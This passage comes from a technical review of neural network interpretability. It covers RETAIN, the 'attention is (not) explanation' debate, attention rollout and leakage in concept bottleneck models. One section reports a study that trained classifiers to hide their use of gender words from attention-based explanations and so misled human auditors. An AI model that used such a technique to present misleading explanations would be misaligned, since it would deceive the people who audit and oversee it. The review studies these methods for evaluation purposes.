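$$\omega_{j,k}=\alpha_j\,\mathbf{w}\cdot(\boldsymbol{\beta}_j\odot\mathbf{u}_k)\,x_{j,k}$$

where *x* is 1 if code *k* appears in visit *j* and 0 otherwise. For example, if α = 0.5, **β** = (1, −0.5), **u** = (2, 2) and **w** = (1, 1), the code contributes 0.5 · (2 − 1) = 0.5. All the contributions and one constant add up exactly to the logit. The visit weight α alone would not be enough, since it doesn't distinguish between the codes in a visit or show whether a code raised or lowered the risk.

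Choi and colleagues used RETAIN to predict heart failure from 18 months of records for 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who did not. They measured how often a model ranks a patient who develops the disease above one who doesn't. RETAIN and an ordinary two-layer recurrent network both scored 0.871. A network with attention in the usual order scored 0.862, and logistic regression on counts of codes scored 0.790. The interpretable design lost no measurable accuracy here, although it needed about three times as many passes through the training data as the ordinary recurrent network.

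The evidence about the explanations is much more limited, since it comes from one patient. The patient made a series of visits for skin problems, and later for a heart rhythm disorder, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. RETAIN estimated the risk of heart failure at 24.7%, and the skin codes contributed little to this estimate. With the visits in reverse order, the estimate fell to 9.0%.

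When Choi and colleagues added two medications for the rhythm disorder, the risk fell to 21.7%. The medications had negative contributions, and they also reduced the contributions of the valve disease and the rhythm disorder at the last visit, because α and **β**, which the formula treats as fixed, depend on the other codes in the record. As with B-cos networks, the contributions add up exactly for the record as it stands, but a doctor can't tell from them how much the risk would change if a code were missing.

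### Comparing attention with other measures

Most text classifiers placed attention on top of a recurrent network. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this design on film reviews, news, tweets, hospital discharge summaries, questions about texts and pairs of sentences. Their main network was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over long passages.

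"Attention is not Explanation" first compares attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to the word and the change in the output when the word is deleted. It compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they are unrelated. With a recurrent encoder, the average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks and classes, and the correlation with deletion from 0.05 to 0.44. With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84. This is strong evidence that much of the disagreement arises because the recurrent network mixes information from different words.

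Jain and Wallace then tested whether different weights would have changed the prediction. They kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text, and found many texts whose output barely changed even though one word had originally received a large weight. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for questions). For many texts, they found weights that were almost maximally different. In one negative film review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

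Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in them are almost enough to make the diagnosis, and moving attention away from these words changed the prediction.

These experiments show that attention to other words could have produced the same prediction, but not that the weights played no part in it. In the three-position example, the network used the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, even if other weights would have given the same result. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth, that many irrelevant words in a text may lower the correlation, and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

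### Removing the most attended states

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention correctly ranks the hidden states by importance, which is a weaker requirement than identifying the important words. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the final classifier on the new average. The networks sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

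Removing the state with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. In most cases, however, neither removal changed the predicted class. This may be partly because texts are repetitive. For example, a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

Serrano and Smith removed states one after another, from the highest attention weight down, until the predicted class changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. They compared the attention ranking with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. For every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In 10 of the 16 networks, it needed fewer on more than half of all texts. Some networks kept their prediction until a large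 fraction of several hundred states had been removed, and an explanation that includes so many states is of little use.

The formula for the logit suggests why gradients did better. The gradient of *z* with respect to αₜ is *p*ₜ, the position's own logit. Attention measures how much of a state goes into the average but doesn't directly measure how strongly that state supports the class. For example, a state with a weight of 0.8 and a *p* of zero contributes nothing to the logit.

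As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, the encoder made a large difference. Without one, attention was about as good as gradients or better, and the decision changed after far fewer removals. Networks whose encoders combined only a few neighbouring words also changed their decisions sooner than those with recurrent encoders. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, a milder verdict than Jain and Wallace's title. Their test depends on changes in the predicted class, so it can miss states that shift only the probabilities.

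### The reply: test the whole model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the layer that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text. An average review in one of the datasets has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one output. Nobody had shown that a single trained network would produce such weights across a whole dataset.

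Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether attention improved the networks' performance. They trained versions with the attention weights frozen at equal values, so the layer took a plain average. On two news tasks, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on the positive class, with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped these tasks because a plain average did almost as well, which would explain why shuffling the weights has little effect.

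They also trained the network eight times from different random starting points. The attention weights were fairly stable across runs for short film reviews but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights for these patients is less remarkable than it had seemed.

Next, they trained an adversary, a complete network whose task was to match the original's predictions while using different attention. For each text, training minimised

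$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}_a\,\|\,\boldsymbol{\alpha}_b)$$

where TVD is the distance between the two networks' predictions, KL is a measure of how far their attention weights diverge, and λ sets how much divergence counts. Such adversaries exist. On long film reviews, one had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original's 0.902, with an average divergence of 0.615 on a scale that ends at 0.69. But for the same difference in attention, the predictions changed considerably more than in Jain and Wallace's search.

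Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler diagnostic network, which processes each word without its context and uses the supplied weights to average the results. If attention gives more weight to useful words, its weights should help this network too. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Network and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
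|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Diagnostic, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Diagnostic, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Diagnostic, from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Diagnostic, from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The diagnostic network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned by itself, so ordinary attention is not arbitrary. The adversary's weights worked much worse on three of the four tasks, and on film reviews they were worse than equal weights.

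But the last row also supports the critics. The adversary scored 0.905 on long film reviews, while the diagnostic network scored only 0.700 using the adversary's attention weights. A network can therefore classify well even when its attention is a poor guide to the useful words. The diagnostic test also measures which words help a second network, and the first may have relied on different ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advise caution about treating attention as the one true explanation of a prediction. They defend it mainly as a plausible explanation that researchers can test for each model and dataset.

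### Training a network to hide what it uses

A developer may also have a reason to make attention misleading. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose words that a model was not supposed to use, such as "she" and "Mr", and added a penalty to training:

$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_t \alpha_t m_t\Big)$$

where *m*ₜ is 1 for a forbidden word and 0 for any other. The penalty is zero when forbidden words receive no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 1. It doesn't stop the network from using the words.

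One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most female surgeons and most male non-surgeons from the data to encourage the network to rely on gender. An LSTM classified 96.4% of biographies correctly with the gender words and 93.3% without them. In the ordinary network, these words received 50.3% of the attention. When training penalized attention to these words, they received less than 0.1%, and accuracy was still 96.4%.

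Three graduate students then looked at biographies with the attention highlighted. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary network's predictions and none of the manipulated network's. They rated the manipulated network's explanations 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness and the ordinary network's 3.00. An adversary of the kind that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained scored 1.00, because it usually put all its attention on a single uninformative word. The manipulated network still highlighted words such as "medicine", which made its explanations believable.

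The manipulation worked in two ways. In a task where pronouns determined the answer, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on every pronoun to zero after training. The LSTM still classified more than 99% of the texts correctly, because its recurrent connections had copied the information into neighbouring states. The accuracy of a network without recurrent connections fell to about 50%. That network had instead learned such large vectors for the pronouns that even a tiny weight was enough. In the formula for the logit, a weight of 0.01 on a *p* of 50 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a *p* of 1.

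The penalty worked less well on the LSTM when the forbidden words made up an entire film review and only an unrelated sentence was left. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT, a transformer, kept its accuracy of about 91%.

The study shows that an auditor can't rely on attention weights from a company that controls the training. It doesn't show that the weights become misleading without the penalty. However, in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) describe a related effect that can arise in ordinary training, in which the pattern of weights itself carries information to the later layers. For instance, an attention layer might give a high weight to a comma in positive reviews and to a full stop in negative ones. The classifier could then label a review by which punctuation mark dominates the average, although neither mark has anything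 to do with the opinion. Bai and colleagues suggest this is one reason why attention often highlights punctuation.

### Changing the network again to make attention faithful

Tutek and Šnajder attributed the problem to the training task. Keeping each word's information at that word's position doesn't improve classification, so the recurrent network can spread information about the answer across all positions. For one film review, they computed the prediction from each hidden state alone and found that most states gave nearly the same probability as the whole text. Because these values of *p* were almost equal, the attention weights hardly affected the prediction.

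They tried several ways to keep the states closer to the words. One is to join each word's original vector to its hidden state, or add it. Another, called tying, penalises the squared distance between the state **h**ₜ and the word vector **e**ₜ, averaged over the *T* words in the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}}=\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t}\|\mathbf{h}_t-\mathbf{e}_t\|^2$$

where δ sets the strength of the penalty. They also gave the network a second task, in which it had to guess hidden words from the states at their positions, with 15% of the words selected at random.

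The table shows F1 scores in percent for networks with additive attention, the scoring formula given earlier. The number in brackets is the drop in F1 when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights after training.

| Task | Ordinary network | With tying | With hidden-word task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| World or business news | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
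| Baseball or hockey | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| Long film reviews | 88.3 (−13.4) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anaemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

Both changes made the predictions depend more on the attention weights, but usually lowered accuracy by one or two points. Merely joining the word vectors to the states had little effect on most tasks, presumably because the network could keep using the mixed part. Tying also increased sensitivity to shuffling with dot-product attention, another common scoring rule. The hidden-word task was less reliable with that rule, and on both sets of film reviews it made the network slightly less sensitive to shuffling than the ordinary one.

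The original problem was worse in deeper networks. On long film reviews, an ordinary network lost 13.4 points after shuffling when it had one recurrent layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. A three-layer network with tying still lost 21.3 points.

Attention weights can explain a prediction faithfully only if the prediction depends on them, but that dependence isn't sufficient. The test doesn't establish that the highlighted words are responsible for the prediction, and the datasets contained no human annotations to compare with. Tutek and Šnajder recommend tying or the hidden-word task to anyone who wants to interpret attention, but warn that neither is foolproof. Their method also changes the model further, so a developer who adds attention to a network and then ties its states to the words is explaining a network that has been changed twice.

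The attention formula may also matter. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) estimated how much information the hidden states carry about the output. They grouped the states by attention rank, with the most attended state of every text in one group, the second most attended in another, and so on. With a bidirectional LSTM and additive attention, higher-ranked groups tended to carry more information. When the weights were nearly equal, their order indicated little about how much information the states carried.

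This is the most favourable result for attention on recurrent networks, but it is an average over many texts, so the highlighting in any one of them could still be misleading. It also concerns the information present in a state, which the classifier may not use.

Attention may be more trustworthy for some tasks than for others. The 2021 review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* reports a finding that attention agrees with other importance measures and with human judgement on tasks with two texts, such as a question and a passage, but not on tasks with one. Jain and Wallace's results don't support this. Their correlations between attention and gradients were 0.36 to 0.42 for pairs of sentences and 0.20 for questions about news articles, compared with 0.37 to 0.40 for film reviews, which are single texts.

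### Transformers and attention rollout

Transformers already contain attention layers, so displaying their attention weights requires no change to the architecture. With many layers, however, the mixing problem recurs. Each layer uses attention to update the vector at each position with information from other positions, so the vectors that a late layer attends to already combine information from much of the text.

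Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input words. Each layer adds its attention output to the vector that was already there, a shortcut known as a residual connection. Rollout assumes that the two parts count equally. If **W**⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of attention weights in layer *l*, averaged over the layer's parallel sets of weights (its heads), and **I** is the table in which each position draws only on itself, then

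$$\mathbf{A}^{(l)}=\tfrac12\big(\mathbf{W}^{(l)}+\mathbf{I}\big),\qquad \mathbf{R}=\mathbf{A}^{(L)}\cdots\mathbf{A}^{(2)}\mathbf{A}^{(1)}$$

Each row of **R** shows how one final position divides its attention among the input words. Suppose that in the first of two layers, position 2 attends only to position 3, that in the second layer, position 1 attends only to position 2, and that all other positions attend to themselves. After the first layer, position 2 is half word 2 and half word 3. After the second, position 1 is half word 1, a quarter word 2 and a quarter word 3. An attribution based only on the second layer's raw weights would assign everything to position 2 and miss the contribution of word 3.

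Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and ranked the words by how much this changed the output. In the last layer, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. However, raw attention in the first layer alone reached 0.69, so much of rollout's advantage is over raw attention in later layers. On DistilBERT, a larger model trained on ordinary text, then fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the last-layer correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, both too low to be of much use.

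Rollout also estimates each image patch's contribution regardless of which class scores highest, so if a picture contains a cat and a dog, it gives the same map for both. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes this limitation but treats rollout as a fairly direct readout of how a vision transformer routes information. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight each attention head, which makes the map depend on the output but also makes it less of a plain record of attention.

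In models that generate text, each position can draw only on earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias rollout towards the start of the text. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such models and found large artefacts in the resulting maps, at the last two patches of an image. On a question-answering benchmark, the adapted version had an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output.

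Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, examined mathematically what happens to rollout in deep models. Each row of **R** consists of shares that add up to 1. The Dobrushin coefficient κ measures how much the rows differ:

$$\kappa(\mathbf{R})=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij}-R_{kj}|$$

For the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), κ is 0.1. Biccari and colleagues show that when κ is small, every row is close to the average row. The map then hardly depends on which final position a user asks about. This pattern alone is not evidence of learning, because repeated averaging can produce it in a model that has learned nothing.

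Biccari and colleagues trained transformers to estimate people's age from metabolic measurements and found that the rows of the attention rollout matrix became more alike with depth. The average row differed between trained and untrained models, so training does affect rollout. But rollout's ranking of the input variables agreed with that of a gradient-based method only for some of the top variables, and the full rankings were only weakly correlated. Biccari and colleagues note that rollout omits the transformations that determine what information attention passes on, as well as the layers that process this information afterwards. They state that they use rollout to describe how attention spreads through a model, not to explain its output causally.

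Attention remains popular despite these reservations. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed 55 publications from 2020 to early 2024, most of them on models that combine images with text or handle text alone. Attention-based techniques were the most common kind of explanation. Researchers had done little work on residual connections and rarely evaluated explanations systematically.

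*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) uses a more demanding design to test language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2. It redistributes attention inside the model, confirms that 16–24% of it has moved, and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Confirming the move is necessary because an unchanged output is evidence against attention as an explanation only if the intervention changed the attention.

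## Concept bottlenecks trained with the network

A concept bottleneck model for classifying birds first estimates named properties, such as "black wings", and then predicts the species from these estimates. A birdwatcher can check each estimate and correct it. Attention weights show, at best, which parts of an input a network relied on, but not what it computed from them. If a classifier highlights a bird's wing and predicts the wrong species, a birdwatcher can't tell whether it got the colour or the pattern wrong.

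### From input to concepts to label

Researchers used this idea around 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but networks trained directly from pixels to labels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it with a method that works for nearly any network. The developer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a term to the training loss that pushes each unit towards the correct value of its concept. The layers up to and including this one form the concept predictor *g*, and the later layers form the final classifier *f*, so the prediction for an input *x* is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The training examples need concept labels as well as class labels, but the finished model needs only the input.

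Training can minimise two kinds of error together:

$$\mathcal{L}=L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big)$$

The task loss is large when the model gets the label *y* wrong. Each concept loss is large when a unit disagrees with the true value *c*ⱼ of its concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these losses:

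- In independent training, *g* learns to predict concepts from inputs, and *f* learns to predict labels from the true concepts. The two parts first work together when someone uses the model.
- In sequential training, *g* learns first and then stays fixed. *f* learns from the concepts that *g* predicts, including its mistakes.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once from the formula above. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop mattering and the result is an ordinary network.

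Suppose a classifier separates crows from ravens with three concept units, "black wings", "black bill" and "large", and computes the logits

$$z_{\text{crow}}=c_{\text{wings}}+c_{\text{bill}}+2,\qquad z_{\text{raven}}=c_{\text{wings}}+c_{\text{bill}}+4\,c_{\text{large}}$$

For one photograph, the units output 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The crow's logit is 3.8 and the raven's is 2.6, so the model gives "raven" a probability of 23%. A birdwatcher who can see that the bird is large replaces the 0.2 with 1. Changing only this value raises the raven's logit to 5.8 and its probability to 88%.

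Such a concept intervention can also be used to answer "what if" questions, such as whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not found a narrow joint space. Koh and colleagues stress that the intervention changes only the model's estimate of a concept, so it shows how the model responds, not what causes what in the world. Changing a concept has no effect on the prediction if the network outputs its concepts alongside the bird species instead of predicting the species from them.

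### Birds and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no concepts, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs. For the X-rays, the task was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3. They started from image networks already trained on ImageNet and retrained them, so the networks adapted to the concepts.

| Model | Knees, typical error in the grade | Birds, wrong species (%) |
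|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. The sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. One likely reason is that radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the bird task, the joint model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the other two were more than 6 points less accurate. An ordinary network that predicted the concepts as a side task had the lowest error rate, 16.2%. This suggests that concept labels help a network learn, but that forcing the prediction through the concepts reduces accuracy.

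Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with the values in the dataset. On knees, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, accuracy also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours. The bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake.

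The independent models benefited most from interventions, since their classifiers had learned from true concept values. A joint knee model with a low λ got slightly worse when given the true concepts. Koh and colleagues concluded that task and concept accuracy aren't enough to predict whether interventions will work.

They also tried to find the concepts in an ordinary network with linear probes, small models that predict a concept from a weighted sum of a trained network's activations. On knees, the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.84 for the bottleneck and 0.72 for the probes. On birds, the average F1 scores were 0.92 and 0.77. The ordinary networks may have represented the concepts in a more complicated form that linear probes couldn't recover as well. Even a perfect probe wouldn't show how to edit the activations so that one concept changes and the others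 stay the same. Bottlenecks fitted to an already trained network face this problem from the start.

In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background during training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Different species share concepts, so a concept appears against many backgrounds during training and is less tied to any one of them.

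### Leakage

Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so correct yes/no answers are useless here. But the units output probabilities. In joint training, the concept predictor might settle on 0.9 for fur and 0.7 for tail whenever the picture shows a cat, and on 0.7 and 0.9 whenever it shows a dog. All these values round to "yes", so the concepts look perfectly accurate. A classifier that computes

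$$z_{\text{cat}}-z_{\text{dog}}=10\,(c_{\text{fur}}-c_{\text{tail}})$$

gets a difference of 2 for cats and −2 for dogs, and gives the right animal a probability of 88% each time. The animals come from Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, and the numbers are only illustrative.

Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a concept unit carries information beyond its concept and the classifier uses it. Leakage can cause a correct intervention to make the prediction worse. If a user sees that the dog has fur and sets the fur unit to 1, this overwrites the information that identified the dog. The difference becomes 10 · (1 − 0.9) = 1, and the model now gives "cat" a probability of 73%.

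Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to a single unit. On the knee X-rays, joint models with one of the ten concepts had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, nearly as good as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. A classifier given the true value of the same concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The unit must therefore have carried much more information about the severity of the arthritis than its concept did. Sequential and independent models mostly had errors close to those of the classifier given the true concept, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that only independent training might achieve the goals of concept bottlenecks.

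Leakage can occur even when the concept predictor is trained without the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept predictor for "is a 4" and "is a 5" on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives, so the true answer was always "no". They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities. This network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and this distance varies with the shape of the digit.

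Missing concepts make the problem worse. In an artificial task, the label depended on three independent yes/no concepts, but the model had units for only two of them. A classifier given the true values of those two scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, because its units also carried information about the third concept. Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit without a label, hoping it would take up the missing concept. It did not reliably do so, and the named units still carried information beyond their own concepts.

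These results make a bottleneck's weights harder to interpret. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from an estimated "increase in tremors". A large weight on the tremor unit doesn't show that tremors are strongly related to the disease in the data, since the classifier may be using other information encoded in that unit.

### Do the units respond to the right evidence?

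A unit could also predict its concept correctly from the wrong part of the picture. Margeloiu and colleagues used gradient-based heat maps to see which pixels affected each unit. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found similar maps, some centred on the bird's eye, and units that did not need a body part to be visible to predict a property of it.

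The bird labels probably encourage this. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even in photographs where the wings aren't visible. A unit can then predict "black wings" correctly by recognising the crow. High concept accuracy on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a unit detects the concept it is named after.

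The heat maps are post-hoc explanations, and Margeloiu and colleagues concede that such methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, reported heat maps that matched the concepts' meanings in a related design, and concluded that the earlier finding doesn't always hold. The one-unit experiment is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on heat maps.

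### Why the concept loss doesn't create a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the standard architecture does not guarantee reasoning grounded in the defined concepts, contrary to what Gao and colleagues write. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing all the information about its concept, but nothing in the training penalises the unit for containing other information too. A unit could encode the entire image and still have a perfect concept loss, as long as the concept could be read from the unit.

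Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck, adds a penalty for everything in a unit that its concept doesn't determine. For yes/no concepts, it amounts to

$$\gamma\sum_j\big(z_j-\mu(c_j)\big)^2,\qquad \mu(\text{yes})=3,\quad \mu(\text{no})=-3$$

where *z*ⱼ is the unit's value before its conversion to a probability, and γ sets the strength. In the cat and dog example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 correspond to values of about 2.2 and 0.8. The penalty pulls both towards 3, which removes the difference that separated the animals. The model also adds random noise to every unit, so small remaining differences are harder to use. An intervention simply sets the unit to 3 or −3. Bottlenecks that pass logits to the classifier have no such natural value, because no finite logit corresponds to certainty. Koh and colleagues had used the 5th and 95th percentiles of each unit's values instead.

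To test the remedy, Almudévar and colleagues left some image properties out of the concept set and measured how much information about them the bottleneck layer still contained. The table shows this information, excluding what can be inferred from the true concepts, as a percentage of the initial uncertainty about the omitted properties.

| Dataset | Leaked, ordinary bottleneck | Leaked, minimal bottleneck (high γ) | Task accuracy, ordinary (%) | Task accuracy, minimal (%) |
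|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, artificial scenes | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D, artificial scenes | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2, animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The task in the artificial scenes was to name an object's shape, and the chosen concepts contained little information about shape. An ordinary concept bottleneck still named the shape correctly almost every time, so its predictions relied almost entirely on leaked information. A user who read its concept values as the explanation would have learned almost nothing about how it identified the shape.

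The remedy worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, it removed only a small part of the leaked information and still lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it remains difficult on varied data. Average concept accuracy barely changed, and interventions worked better on CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, where ordinary bottlenecks could get worse as an expert corrected more concepts. On AwA2, where little information had leaked, all the models responded to interventions about equally well.

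### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy can't detect leakage, so researchers have proposed separate measures. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the label that the soft concepts **ĉ** add to the yes/no concepts **c**:

$$I(y;\hat{\mathbf{c}}\mid \mathbf{c})=H(y\mid \mathbf{c})-H(y\mid \hat{\mathbf{c}},\mathbf{c})$$

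*H* is the uncertainty about the label, in bits. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, "fur: yes, tail: yes" leaves one bit of uncertainty. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 remove it, so the leakage is one bit.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well learned and true concepts predict the label. Its score is 0 if the learned concepts never do better than the true ones, and approaches 1 as their advantage grows. Other measures require training additional models to estimate quantities of information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the choice of these models affects how stable the results are. They validated their measure mainly on artificial data, where they could control the leakage.

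A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. The score was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.002 for an energy-based one, which rates how well concepts and labels fit together. The energy-based model scored so low because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues examined the internal representation and found that an energy-based model retained 47% of the withheld information in Shapes3D, compared with 18% for the ordinary bottleneck. A leakage score is therefore useful only together with a check that the prediction depends on the concepts.

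### Passing on only yes or no

The most direct fix is to give the classifier hard concepts, meaning yes/no values. Havasi and colleagues trained the concept predictor and the classifier independently. For a new input, their model draws 200 sets of yes/no values from the concept probabilities, runs the classifier on each set and averages the results.

Ordinary concept predictors estimate each concept separately, so they can't represent that fur and scales exclude each other. A classifier can learn to compensate for this if it receives probabilities, but not if it receives hard concepts. Havasi and colleagues therefore also built an autoregressive version, which predicts the concepts one at a time and bases later predictions on earlier ones. They tested it on the birds and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a warning score from signs such as fever and low blood pressure. All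 values in the table are percentages, and concepts count as correct only if the model predicts all of them correctly for the same input.

| Model | Birds, concepts | Birds, species | Hospital, concepts | Hospital, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 | 35.6 | 48.0 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 | 38.7 | 45.9 |
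| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 | 41.0 | 48.5 |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never got all 112 bird concepts right, but it predicted the species correctly in 82% of cases. The autoregressive model's species accuracy was within one percentage point of the best. Its predictions improved when it was given the true concepts, while the soft joint models' predictions got worse.

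Not all of the gain in concept accuracy comes from preventing leakage. Like the hard model, the soft independent model trains its concept predictor without the task, but it got all the bird concepts right in only 48% of cases, compared with 68% for the hard model. The hard model trained for 150 passes through the bird data and the soft one for 60, which may explain the gap. On the hospital records, where both had 20 passes, they scored the same. The hard bird models also had a larger final classifier than the soft ones.

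Hard concepts let a user see everything the classifier receives, but accuracy then depends on the concept set. Both of these datasets had complete sets. If an important concept is missing, a hard bottleneck cannot make up for it. Mahinpei and colleagues add that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together encode a good deal about simple images such as digits, so hard values reduce leakage but don't rule it out.

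### Giving each concept a vector

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, went in the opposite direction and gave each concept more room. Their network computes two vectors for every concept, one for "yes" and one for "no", and a probability *p̂*. The classifier receives the mixture

$$\hat{p}\;\mathbf{v}_{\text{yes}}+(1-\hat{p})\;\mathbf{v}_{\text{no}}$$

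If the model gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1 but an expert knows the wings are white, the expert sets *p̂* to 1. The classifier then receives the full "yes" vector instead of a mixture that was 90% "no". During training, the program makes such corrections at random, with a 25% probability for each concept, so that the classifier learns to respond to them.

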